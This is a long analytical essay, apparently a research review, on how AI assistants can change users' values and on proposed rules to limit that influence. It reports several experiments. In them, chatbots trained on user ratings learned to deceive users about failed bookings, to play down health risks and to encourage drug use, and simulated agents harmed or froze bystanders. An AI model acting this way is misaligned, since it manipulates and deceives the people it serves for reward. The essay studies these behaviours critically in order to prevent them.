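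Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, even up to three-quarters of the training mix, made little difference, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In a booking task, however, filtering only changed how the chatbot deceived users. Instead of learning to claim that a failed booking had gone through, it learned to talk them out of the trip.

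Most of these chatbots could be rewarded without changing what users wanted. The one that encouraged drug use, for example, was rewarded for agreeing with an urge the user already had. Another setting comes closer to an influence incentive. Its users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying cigarettes for the first time. Those who went ahead had a pleasant simulated experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to play down the risks, and many more users went ahead. As in Bob's case, an early push raised later scores. But Williams and colleagues wrote this effect into the simulation, and they call the setting unrealistic.

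They also looked for the longer-term strategies that theory predicts. Conversations of up to ten steps produced no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, which they attribute to unstable training. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to exploit people who reward the wrong things, but not that it can learn to change someone's values over time for a later reward. It is also an early result from small models, with at most 27 billion parameters, and no real people took part.

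*Who's in Charge?* reports a newer test with a larger model and a more common training signal. Developers often train a preference model to predict which answers people will favour, then use its scores as the reward. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to lead an AI to take over a user's judgment, and collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. To imitate stronger training, they had a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, pick the best answer from larger and larger sets. Selecting answers this way barely changed how often the chosen answer took over the user's judgment.

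Users therefore seem to give such answers higher raw ratings, while this preference model was close to neutral. A neutral preference model offers little protection, because its scores don't push the model being trained away from the behaviour it starts with. The test covered beliefs and actions as well as values, and the model that graded the answers was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

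### Years of use, and change on both sides

Worries about value change mostly concern people who use an assistant for years, and these studies followed people for much less time. Teng's participants had four persuasive chats and one follow-up about two weeks later. Rahman's experiment took about half an hour. *Who's in Charge?* covered a year of ratings but couldn't follow a user from one conversation to the next. Small shifts might fade each time, as they did in Rahman's experiment, or add up if someone has the same kind of conversation every evening.

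To find out how much AI systems change people's values, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different assistants, or to none, and measure their values repeatedly over a long period. A comparison group is even more important over years because people also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Their answers can vary even within two weeks, as they did in Keswani's kidney study.

These studies also let only one side change, either the AI or its users. The chatbots in the experiments with people adjusted their replies to the conversation, but no one retrained them on what the participants said. In Williams's experiment the chatbot did learn, but its users were simulations that followed instructions. To find out whose values would change more under super co-alignment, researchers would have to let an AI keep learning from the people who use it over a long period, and measure the values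 of both before and after.

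## Which changes of value are acceptable, and who can judge?

Even a perfect record of how AI changes people's values would not settle which changes are acceptable. To show why, Carroll and colleagues pair the story of Bob, whom an AI turns into a conspiracy theorist, with that of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. Her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she gives 10 points to a time step without a nudge and −100 to one with a nudge. A nudge energizes her, and she then gives −100 to a step without a nudge and 100 to a step with one.

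These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the AI's actions have the same effects in both cases, so a rule based only on the mathematics must treat Bob and Diana alike. It cannot get Diana moving without also converting Bob. Many people would want an AI to protect Bob and nudge Diana, although Carroll and colleagues point out that Diana may be right to want some peace.

One could object that a fuller model would include whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on what the model leaves out, but they reply that nobody could get every relevant fact from people or write a separate rule for every kind of influence a general-purpose AI might have. The model also gives Diana no way to express a view about being changed, which seems an important omission here. Each θ scores what the AI does, but no θ can directly score the change from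 one θ to another. Tests of acceptable change try to supply what the model leaves out.

### Agreeing beforehand

The simplest test is whether the person agrees to the change before it happens. This protects Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and it allows Diana's trainer to nudge her if she asked for that on a more energetic day.

But people can't always know what they are agreeing to. Paul (2019) imagines an invitation to become a vampire. However much you learn beforehand, you can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, her main real-life example is having a first child. Parents learn something they couldn't have learned any other way, and what they care about most also changes. So they can't work out in advance how good parenthood will be for them, and they will later judge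 it by different standards.

Some philosophers think Paul exaggerates the problem. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who cared for a much younger sibling already has some evidence about parenthood. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, though nobody can describe it, and it seems reasonable to look. Paul replies that someone who relies on other people's ratings is no longer choosing based on what her own life would be like.

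The mystery box is a good answer for parenthood because there are plenty of parents to ask. But nobody has lived alongside a superintelligence, so people who agreed now to let one help reshape their values would have nobody with that experience to ask.

Gradual change causes a different problem. The encyclopedia entry observes that smiling at a new acquaintance doesn't transform anyone, nor does having coffee or dinner together, but a person may be very different after decades of love. Similarly, Alice could approve a thousand small suggestions from her assistant without ever agreeing to how much they changed her as a person.

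### Approving afterwards

Perhaps a change is acceptable if people are glad of it once it has happened. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options, as when a cafeteria lists its healthiest dishes first. Under their test, a nudge is acceptable if the people it affects would judge afterwards that it made them better off, assuming they had all the evidence and plenty of time, and made no errors in reasoning.

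Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes a man who prefers to remain childless. The government nudges him into adopting, and he comes to love the child and is glad he was nudged. The nudge therefore passes the test, but it seems wrong, because the government gave him new ends instead of helping him achieve the ones he had. Asking what he would think if he were free of errors, as the test requires, doesn't solve the problem, because he has made no error and values his life as a parent.

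Bob also approves once he believes the conspiracy theories. This is a general weakness of judging by later approval, because successful manipulation can produce the approval too.

Even harmless kinds of gladness can be a poor guide to what to choose. In another of Pettigrew's cases, adapted from Harman, Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will have a very high risk of aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and be glad she had that one, but this is a bad reason not to wait.

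A designer could require approval both before and after the change. This would block the nudge to adopt, but Pettigrew argues that the combined test fails too. It also brings back the difficulty of consenting to a change one can't foresee. Paul and Sunstein (2025) point out in *As Judged by Themselves* that, for some life-changing choices, people might be happy whichever way they went. If Alice would be equally content as a keen cook or a devoted burger-bar customer, her future approval gives the assistant no guidance, and the assistant or its designer ends up choosing between the two.

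### What a better-informed self would want

Another approach is to ask what the person would want if she knew more and thought more clearly. Carroll and colleagues trace this idea to philosophers who imagined an ideal observer who is fully informed, impartial and calm. They also trace it to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who added that the imagined person should be more like the person she wishes she were. By this test, Bob's conversion is unacceptable if the conspiracy theories are false, because a better-informed Bob wouldn't believe them.

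Somebody still has to decide which ways of thinking are mistakes. Pettigrew discusses a worker who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200. The extra £60 would do more for his happiness in retirement than it does now, but he cares much less about his retired self than about his present one. Some experts would call that irrational, and others would say he is entitled to that preference. The worker's ideal self saves more only if whoever defines that ideal self considers the preference irrational.

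Paul's argument also applies here. If nobody can know what parenthood is like without becoming a parent, then a fully informed self must have become one, and may have acquired a parent's values by doing so. So it may be impossible for a self to know both lives without being changed by either.

In practice, an AI would have to estimate what such a self would want. It could tell Alice that a wiser version of her would agree with it, and she could not check this by asking that wiser self.

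### Examining the reasons and turning back

All these tests rely on a judgment from some version of the person. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of essays by Nora Ammann, instead considers how the change happens. Ammann argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes procedures. An election's legitimacy, for example, depends on whether it was fair, not on whether it produced a good government.

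Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to jazz and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley has no particular interest in jazz, but a recommendation system keeps playing videos about it until Finley becomes obsessed. Ammann thinks Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not, because Daniel directed his own and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Finley's case is somewhere in between.

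This account lets us distinguish Bob's case from Diana's without first deciding whether exercise is good or conspiracy theories are bad. If Diana hired her trainer and can dismiss it, while Bob never asked for what he sees, her change seems more legitimate than his. If Bob went looking for the theories and Diana's employer installed the trainer, his change might be the more legitimate one.

A related test is whether the person could examine the reasons for the change. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) rejects an influential view that defines manipulation as influence that its target isn't, or couldn't easily be, aware of. This definition leaves unclear whether the target must be unaware of a message's purpose, of how it works on the mind, or of the fact that an AI wrote it. Klenk also gives the example of a digital health assistant that tells a user she should be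 ashamed of ordering a meal. She can see what it is trying to do, but shame may still move her where an argument wouldn't.

An AI can also influence people without giving them reasons they can examine. The chatbots in Rahman's experiment asked questions without recommending anything, yet their users' stated priorities shifted for a while. But many harmless changes don't come from reasons either, as when Daniel learned to love jazz mainly by listening to it.

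Reversibility is an imperfect test of whether a change is acceptable. Some good changes, such as becoming a parent, are permanent. A more serious problem is that the changed person decides whether to turn back. Bob could recover his ordinary views by avoiding conspiracy theories, but as a believer he doesn't want to. People also sometimes have good reason to prevent themselves from turning back. Alice told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food because she expected her resolve to weaken. A strict rule that every change must stay reversible would stop the assistant from following that instruction.

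Ammann presents her account as a starting point. She plans to test it on parenting and education, where it looks weakest because young children have little control over how adults shape them. Her account is also cautious enough to forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, unless the process somehow made the change legitimate for each person. She accepts this restriction because she thinks abandoning legitimacy could lead to much worse outcomes.

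### Weighing one self against another

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of past, present and future selves. Each self gets a weight, the weights add up to one, and the best option is the one with the highest weighted total of the selves' utilities, allowing for uncertainty about what will happen.

Bob's case shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose his present self has weight w and the self he will become has weight 1 − w, and each scores all ten steps by his own values. If the AI leaves Bob alone, both selves have ordinary views and the total is 100 for any w. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, the total is

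−1,000w + 1,000(1 − w) = 1,000 − 2,000w.

Leaving Bob alone is therefore better only if his present self has a weight above 0.45. Diana's numbers are the same, so nudging her is better only if her tired self has a weight below 0.45. To leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, a designer would have to weight their selves differently, for reasons that aren't in the numbers.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the rational core of Pettigrew's theory puts almost no limits on the weights given to different selves. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can commit now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to, but knows that when he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who resemble the present one, which favours the commitment. Burri then imagines Fernanda,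 who wants portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same advice, she should commit the money to portraits. One could add a rule that gives morally better values more weight, but then the moral judgment would settle the matter, rather than the weighing.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul also objects that the theory treats a person's future selves as other people and that it needs a common scale for comparing their scores. Slow change is another problem when an AI influences people. If the AI shifts someone's values a little each month, each new self closely resembles the one before and so gets a high weight, however far her values eventually move from where they started.

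*Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) points out that a person's preferences about which values to have can also differ before and after a great change. Parents, for example, often come to want to have had the particular child they had. Giving authority to the values a person wants to have may therefore leave open whether the earlier or the later self should judge.

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a deeper doubt about whether either self can speak for the other. In his example, a young Russian socialist will inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will make him lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if this happens, she should think of him as no longer existing. When Alice asks her assistant to ignore her earlier instructions, it is in a similar position to the wife.

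In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) argues that being the same person over time is a matter of psychological and physical continuity. The psychological connections come in degrees, and when they weaken, past commitments may bind a person less. This doesn't clearly favour the young socialist, because if the rich older man is almost a different person, he has little right to cancel the young man's wishes but also less reason to be bound by them.

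The view is also risky as guidance for an AI. If a large enough change in Alice makes her earlier instructions less binding, an assistant could escape those instructions by changing her. At the very least, her later self's authority would have to depend on who caused the change.

### Wanting only what one can get

Sometimes a person has never wanted anything different. Adaptive preferences form when people adjust their wants to what they can have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Jon Elster named his 1983 book on the subject *Sour Grapes*. Not everyone thinks such preferences are a defect, and Donald Bruckner defended them in a 2009 publication.

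The woman whose family never let her study, and who says she doesn't want to, passes most of the tests. She never wanted an education, so no earlier wish counts against her present one. She approves of her life. Her reason for not wanting to study also survives examination, because longing for something out of reach would make her miserable. The do-nothing baseline doesn't reveal the problem either, because without AI she still wouldn't have wanted to study.

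But people can easily misuse the idea of adaptive preferences to dismiss what others say about their own lives. Research on how disabled people judge their welfare suggests that it is hard to compare someone's life before and after a change as large as becoming disabled. An outsider who assumes that a contented disabled person has merely lowered her hopes may be mistaken. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes observes that society readily offers disabled people the role of "brave inspiration" but much less often presents them as people thriving in unconventional bodies.

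A more respectful test is to make the missing option available. If the woman has a college place, the money to take it up and no family pressure, and still declines, we have much better reason to believe her. Even then she may need time, since a preference formed over twenty years probably won't disappear in a week.

AI could create adaptive preferences by controlling what people can choose, without trying to persuade anyone. If Alice's assistant always orders dinner and never suggests cooking, she may stop wanting to cook. On a larger scale, if AI systems took over most work and government, people might come to value only the roles left to them. Under Zeng's principles, humans and AI are supposed to reach shared values, and this kind of resignation could be mistaken for agreement.

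### Telling values from slogans and pressure

Anyone who judges a change also needs to know what people valued in the first place, and neither their choices nor their words are a reliable guide. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who puts her career before her relationships. Her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or is giving in to social pressure. Similarly, a written phrase such as "Family Values" may express a carefully considered position or only show which political side someone is on.

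The paper calls for "thick" models of value, which record why something matters to people and how it relates to their other values. It also uses the word "co-alignment", but in a different sense from Zeng's. Edelman and colleagues want to simultaneously align AI systems and institutions, such as companies and governments, with what people value. They don't ask people to work out shared values with AI.

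Their main example is a study by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, in which a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some first cited the Bible and said ChatGPT should tell her not to have one. After reflection, they considered things like whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience, and whether she could connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. The researchers define values as criteria like these, which people use to make choices and care about as more than a means to something else.

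Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by following one value instead of another in a particular situation. The researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph" showing which values people considered wiser in which contexts. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that both the process and the result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

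This suggests that a change may also count as an improvement if the new value corrects an error or omission in an old one, or provides a way to settle a conflict between two others. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for her listener, and use that to decide when to be blunt and when to be gentle. Edelman and colleagues consider the rejection of slavery more than a shift in taste because more general moral principles supported it.

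The method may filter out too much, however. For some believers, following scripture is itself a value they live by, and an interview that replaces it with access to mentors may have changed their view instead of uncovering it. The interviewer was also a language model, which may have shifted what people emphasised. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, and say it is an open question how to tell whether an AI is giving someone real moral help or subtly manipulating her.

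### When one party is far more capable

That question becomes much harder if the AI understands people better than they understand themselves. Most of these tests require the person to do something, such as foresee what she is agreeing to, find the flaw in an argument or notice that she wants to turn back. A superintelligence could predict how she would do each of these and choose an influence she would accept. Its arguments might also be excellent, but she might be unable to tell excellent arguments from ones chosen only because she would accept them.

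Edelman and colleagues mention several ways philosophers have tried to justify shared rules, and two of them would give humans very different levels of protection. One bases the rules on mutual self-interest, which does little to protect a party whose cooperation nobody needs, and a superintelligence might need nothing from people. The other holds that rules are fair if nobody could reasonably reject them. People could reasonably reject an arrangement in which an AI rewrote their values for its own convenience, even if they had no power to stop it.

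The second standard is much better for the weaker side, but people have to understand an arrangement before they can object to it. An AI that shapes values together with people could also change what they consider reasonable. Both sides might then have an equal say in the discussion while only the AI could foresee where it would lead.

A supporter of super co-alignment can reply that influence can be fair without equal understanding. Otherwise, nobody could fairly bring up a child, since children can't evaluate their schooling in advance. Adults also accept influence from those who know more than they do, relying on doctors, courts and universities whose work they couldn't check themselves.

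This reply shows that a difference in ability isn't enough to make influence unfair. But people trust teachers partly because other people can check on them. Parents compare schools, inspectors visit, and other teachers can recognise bad teaching. No human expert could check a superintelligence this way. Other AI systems might help, but only if they didn't share its faults, and in Rahman's experiment the chatbots from three companies moved people in almost the same direction. Edelman and colleagues add that democratic feedback and regulation can take years or decades to work, while technology changes much faster.

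Human institutions are also a mixed precedent, since some have taught people to accept their own oppression. People often discovered this by comparing their lives with the lives of people the institution hadn't taught, which would be difficult if everyone used the same few AI systems. Most pupils also grow up and can eventually judge what their teachers did to them, but a person living with a superintelligence might never be able to judge how it had influenced them.

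## Can an AI leave room for values to change without steering them?

If people can't reliably judge an AI's influence once it has changed them, developers could try to build an AI that gains nothing by steering them or isn't allowed to. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring an AI whose user's values can change. Four of them score the AI by the user's values at each moment, by their values at the start, by their values at the end, or by only what happens one step ahead. Each of these fails in a simple case. The other four account more carefully for how the person develops.

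### Scoring by the values a person would have had

A designer can score each step by the values the person would have held at that point if the AI had done nothing. These values can change over time, so the AI doesn't hold Alice in March to what she wanted in January. If her development without the AI is uncertain, the score averages over the possibilities:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | no action) × R_θ(step t).

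This protects Bob if he starts with ordinary views, because he would have kept them. Suppose instead that he already believes the conspiracy theories and would recover after one step without them. Over ten steps, an AI that plans everything at the start scores 100 points by showing him one more theory, then another 9 × 10 = 90 by stopping. An AI that makes a new plan at every step never stops. Each time, Bob is still a believer, so the AI can score 100 immediately by showing one more theory and plan to stop at the next step. Carroll and colleagues also find that an AI that replans keeps showing Bob theories if he already believes them.

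Derek does no better than before. Without his assistant, he would keep his ambition and never act on it. The values he would have had therefore always favour poetry, so the assistant pushes him into a life he hates. The clickbait reader has the same problem. Left alone, she would have stayed trusting, and a trusting reader gives clickbait 10 points per step and news 6. Ten steps of clickbait score 100 and ten steps of news score 60, although her own ratings at the time give the clickbait a total of only 19.

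This kind of scoring also gives the AI no credit for helping someone do better than they would have done alone. If Charlie would have kept his unhealthy patterns of thought without the therapy chatbot, the designer scores the chatbot by those patterns.

### Forbidding influence, or choosing one self

A stricter rule turns the do-nothing baseline into a constraint. The AI may satisfy the person's values at each moment, but only through policies that leave every possible way those values could develop exactly as likely as it would have been without the AI. This protects both Bob and Derek, but it leaves the AI with nothing to do in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider. Because θ includes beliefs, the rule could even stop an assistant from telling Alice that the salad comes drenched in oil, since knowing this would change how she rates it.

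Developers could check such a rule only through experiments on groups of users. *Constructive Alignment* cites a randomised study in which people lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election. They followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. A recommender always has to show something, so Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction in the clickbait example. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

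A designer could instead pick one set of values and score every step by it. This works for Bob and Diana if the designer picks the values of ordinary Bob and energised Diana. Carroll and colleagues don't object when the chosen values lead to good behaviour, but somebody would have to make a great many such choices for a general-purpose assistant. Choosing a set of values also doesn't ensure that the person keeps them. If the designer picks Derek's ambition, the assistant turns him into someone who no longer has it.

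### Acting only when every self agrees

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule, ParetoUD, that avoids choosing between selves. Let EU_θ(π) be the total reward expected from policy π when the values θ judge every step. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ,

where π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, and a θ is reachable if some policy could lead the person to have it. From the policies that pass, the AI picks one that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other passing policy is better by some θ and at least as good by all the rest.

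Suppose the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories on k of H steps. Judged by his ordinary views, the total is

10(H − k) − 100k = 10H − 110k.

Doing nothing scores 10H, so even a single exposure fails the test. Making the exposure unlikely doesn't help, since even a 1 per cent chance lowers the score by 1.1 points on average. Bob the believer would welcome every exposure, but the rule requires both versions of him to agree, so the AI can only do nothing. Diana's numbers are the same, so her trainer never nudges her.

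The rule does sometimes allow an AI to act. In another example from the paper, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI could talk Taylor into either. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the rule permits the AI to encourage either career. It doesn't determine which one the AI should choose, so a developer who earned a commission from a cooking school could have the AI encourage cooking without breaking the rule.

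| Rule | Bob, with ordinary views | Derek | Diana, while tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score by the values they would have had | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
| Forbid any influence | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
| Choose one set of values | Depends on the choice | Pushes him into poetry if the designer picks his ambition | Depends on the choice |
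| Require every reachable self to agree | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

ParetoUD also becomes more restrictive as AI becomes more persuasive. A system that could turn Alice into a fanatic must also satisfy the values she would have as a fanatic, even if it would never make her one. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if the rule permits no action, developers should ask whether to build the system. This is sensible advice for a recommender that can radicalise people, but less helpful for the woman whose family never let her study. If her present values rank going to college below staying at home, that alone is enough for ParetoUD to forbid an AI from encouraging her to go.

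### Removing the reward for changing people

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a training method based on the first of these ideas, judging an AI as if people's preferences had developed without it. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A user's political beliefs might be an example.

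A recommendation can earn clicks by two routes. It can suit the tastes a user already has, or it can change her tastes so that she clicks more later. The method keeps the first route and cuts the second. To score an action a, it calculates

U(a, Z_ā),

where U is the total reward and Z_ā stands for the preferences that would have followed some default action ā. The AI can still change what the user wants, but the change adds nothing to its score.

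Developers have to estimate those preferences. They can simulate a default policy they trust, apply a rule for how tastes usually develop, or assume that tastes stay as they are. The last option is the simplest, but it risks lock-in because it scores by the user's initial values. Updating the record of the user's tastes more often, which helped in Tomašev's simulations, would reduce that risk.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. A short cut would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short cut. The path-specific agent is scored as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so the short cut looks worthless and the agent goes the long way.

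When the researchers made this agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short cut. They regard this as useful flexibility, since the agent responds to the current state of the world. The same flexibility is more worrying when applied to preferences, because a recommender that had accidentally made someone a partisan could go on benefiting from the change.

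They also tested the method on simulated recommenders, which showed articles of ten types to ten types of user. The users became more interested in whatever they saw. Every ten steps, the training program replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best, which rewarded recommenders for making users more predictable. All the path-specific versions slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningful harm to accuracy, and they added less than 15 per cent to the training time. But preferences kept changing. Even recommenders that chose articles at random changed them a little, and accurate ones changed them more because they kept showing the same topics.

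So removing the incentive protects people only if their preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing those preferences rarely do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influence from many directions. But they also describe a user for whom the most interesting content happens to be radicalising. The temporary shift in Rahman's experiment, which nobody aimed for, is another reason to doubt that preferences are stable.

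Farquhar's and Carroll's groups define "incentive" differently. Under Farquhar's definition, a path-specific AI has no incentive to control preferences, because changing them does not raise its score. Under Carroll's broader definition, it may still have an influence incentive if every policy that scores best happens to change people.

Experiments can't measure these effects beyond a single step, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions. They also have to decide which parts of a person are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision. If developers protect political beliefs but not taste in music, the AI still gains by making that taste more predictable. But if they protect taste in music, an AI music teacher gets no credit when a pupil learns to love difficult music.

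### Governing how preferences change

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran assume that AI will influence people even when it isn't rewarded for doing so. They therefore focus on governing how a person's preferences change over time. Their AI tries to maximise an estimate of the person's well-being over a whole period, subject to five conditions. The table also applies each condition to Bob's conversion, which the paper doesn't discuss.

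| Condition | What it requires | Would it protect Bob? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Passing wants, practical goals, identity and values don't conflict too much over time | Not if he believes wholeheartedly |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, the person doesn't wish things had gone differently | No, because he approves |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to where they would be under a chosen baseline | Yes, if the limit is tight enough |
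| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape preferences don't grow | Yes, if the theories are false |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the AI is about what someone wants, the more it keeps her options open | Only while the AI is unsure |

Epistemic integrity gives Bob his clearest protection, but it applies only to factual errors and leaves out moral disagreement. If an AI changed someone's moral views without telling her anything false, most of the protection would have to come from bounded influence. That condition compares the person's average preferences under the AI's policy with her average preferences under the baseline. If Δₜ is the distance between the two at time t, the AI must satisfy

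Δₜ ≤ δ at every step, and Σₜ Δₜ ≤ B.

Comparing averages can miss an assistant's influence. Suppose Alice would have given health a weight of 0.5 without the assistant. If the assistant is equally likely to make her care only about health or only about pleasure, her average weight is still 0.5, so Δₜ is zero even though the assistant is certain to transform her values. Armstrong and colleagues identified a similar loophole in rules that fix only the odds of each goal. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes, as the ban on influence does, would close it.

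The total is too strict in a different way, because a lasting change counts again at every step. If B is 5, a lasting shift of 0.1 uses up the allowance in 50 steps. An assistant that helped Alice discover a lifelong love of jazz would eventually exceed the limit, however happy she was about it.

Some of the conditions could even encourage steering. Suppose Alice's craving for burgers conflicts with her concern for her health. An assistant can reduce the conflict by helping her enjoy salad or by making her care less about her health, and both count as progress under the measure of coherence. Similarly, an AI can meet the endorsement condition by shaping the person whose endorsement it needs. Carroll and colleagues found the same weakness in scoring by final values, though here the other conditions can limit the damage.

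Governing preferences is therefore a form of steering, and the paper doesn't claim to be neutral. It accepts that the baseline and the limits are normative choices. For example, a designer might compare an AI tutor with a human tutor instead of with no tutor. The paper also accepts that protecting people's agency may require intervention where existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. Someone then has to decide which preferences justify intervention.

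The framework adds a way to see who is steering people's values. It separates the actions the AI chooses from the design of the interaction, which companies and institutions control and which includes how a screen presents the options. Under the framework, systems with more influence should 

meet stronger guarantees. People could then argue about a stated limit on influence, which is hard to do when the limit is hidden in a company's training methods. But the conditions don't require that the person being influenced be able to set the limits.

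### Keeping people's options open

Another approach avoids modelling preferences. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an assistant should increase a person's control over her surroundings instead of inferring her goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) presents a version that works in more complex settings.

Both use a quantity called empowerment. Myers and colleagues define it as the mutual information between a person's current action and the later state of the world, which is how much knowing the action helps to predict that state. Suppose Alice is in a corridor with two doors and is equally likely to try either. If both are open, her choice determines which room she ends up in, and her empowerment is one bit. If a box blocks one door, and trying that door leaves her in the corridor, her choice still affects where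 she ends up. If boxes block both doors, her choice has no effect and her empowerment is zero.

To estimate this, the method learns to predict future states both with and without knowing the human's action. It rewards the assistant when knowing the action improves the prediction. This reward doesn't depend on θ, so the assistant doesn't gain directly by giving Alice wants that are easier to satisfy. If her values change, she may still have the options that suit her new values.

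Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and getting what one wants. Over a long enough horizon,

√E ≤ (β/e) × J,

where E is empowerment, J is the human's average reward, β is again her reliability and e is about 2.718. More empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum reward. The proof assumes that every state is reachable and that goals are spread evenly over all states. Real goals are not, since few people want to spend the evening in the broom cupboard.

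In the cooking game Overcooked, the assistant helped a simulated cook that imitated human players. It scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3 in three kitchens, compared with 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3 for an assistant that moved at random and 60.3, 6.0 and 39.2 for one that inferred the cook's reward. The new method clearly helped, but the comparison is weak evidence about goal inference in general, because the version tested scored about the same as random movement in two kitchens and much worse in the third. Myers and colleagues did not test their assistant with real people.

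The method measures the options a person uses, which may be fewer than she has. If Alice always takes the left door, her action carries no information, so her empowerment is zero even when both doors are open. An assistant would then have little reason to keep the right door clear in case she changes her mind. For the same reason, it might not protect the option to study for the woman who never tries to. Earlier definitions avoid this problem by measuring how much control a person could have if she acted differently, but that is harder to estimate.

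Keeping options open can also conflict with what people want. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer places to go on holiday after having a child. Few people would want an assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason. Alice also gives up options deliberately when she asks her assistant to refuse to order unhealthy food. A person who makes a commitment is often trying to become someone who no longer considers the alternatives.

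The assistant's developers must also decide whose options count. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grid worlds with boxes and walls. They trained the assistant either to empower the user or to serve the goal it inferred the user had. The table shows how often, in 100 layouts for each set of abilities, the bystander ended up less empowered than when the assistant acted at random.

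| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to serve her inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the game. In another, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left the bystander trapped because the user never needed to go to that corner.

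Goal inference and empowerment did not differ significantly in how they affected bystanders when the assistant could move only nearby boxes, but goal inference was much worse for bystanders when the assistant had more power. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to prevent it. The empowerment assistant has less reason to interfere because it assumes the bystander will move about when it calculates the user's empowerment.

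They also tried rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment, weighted equally. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. These were simulations with a bystander who never learned to avoid the assistant, so the percentages don't predict what would happen in an office or a hospital. But the simulations show that an assistant can protect one person's freedom to change while making another worse off. Zeng's society would have to decide how to weigh the interests of AI systems in such trade-offs as well, since those would also count.

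### How much change, and what kind

The co-alignment proposals have their own safeguards, such as BiCA's limit on drift from a starting policy. The bounded-influence condition in *Constructive Alignment* improves on this by measuring change from a baseline that can move. But both limit how far someone changes, regardless of whether the change is good. If Alice's weight on health rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the measured change is the same whether she has learned to enjoy vegetables or her assistant has shamed her into eating them.

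Distance is also a poor guide to how much a change matters. Alice switches between salad and burgers when her weight on health passes about 0.42, so a drop from 0.43 to 0.41 changes her dinner, while a drop from 0.9 to 0.6 doesn't. An AI with a strict drift limit could therefore target people who are close to switching, such as undecided voters, because a small push could change their choice.

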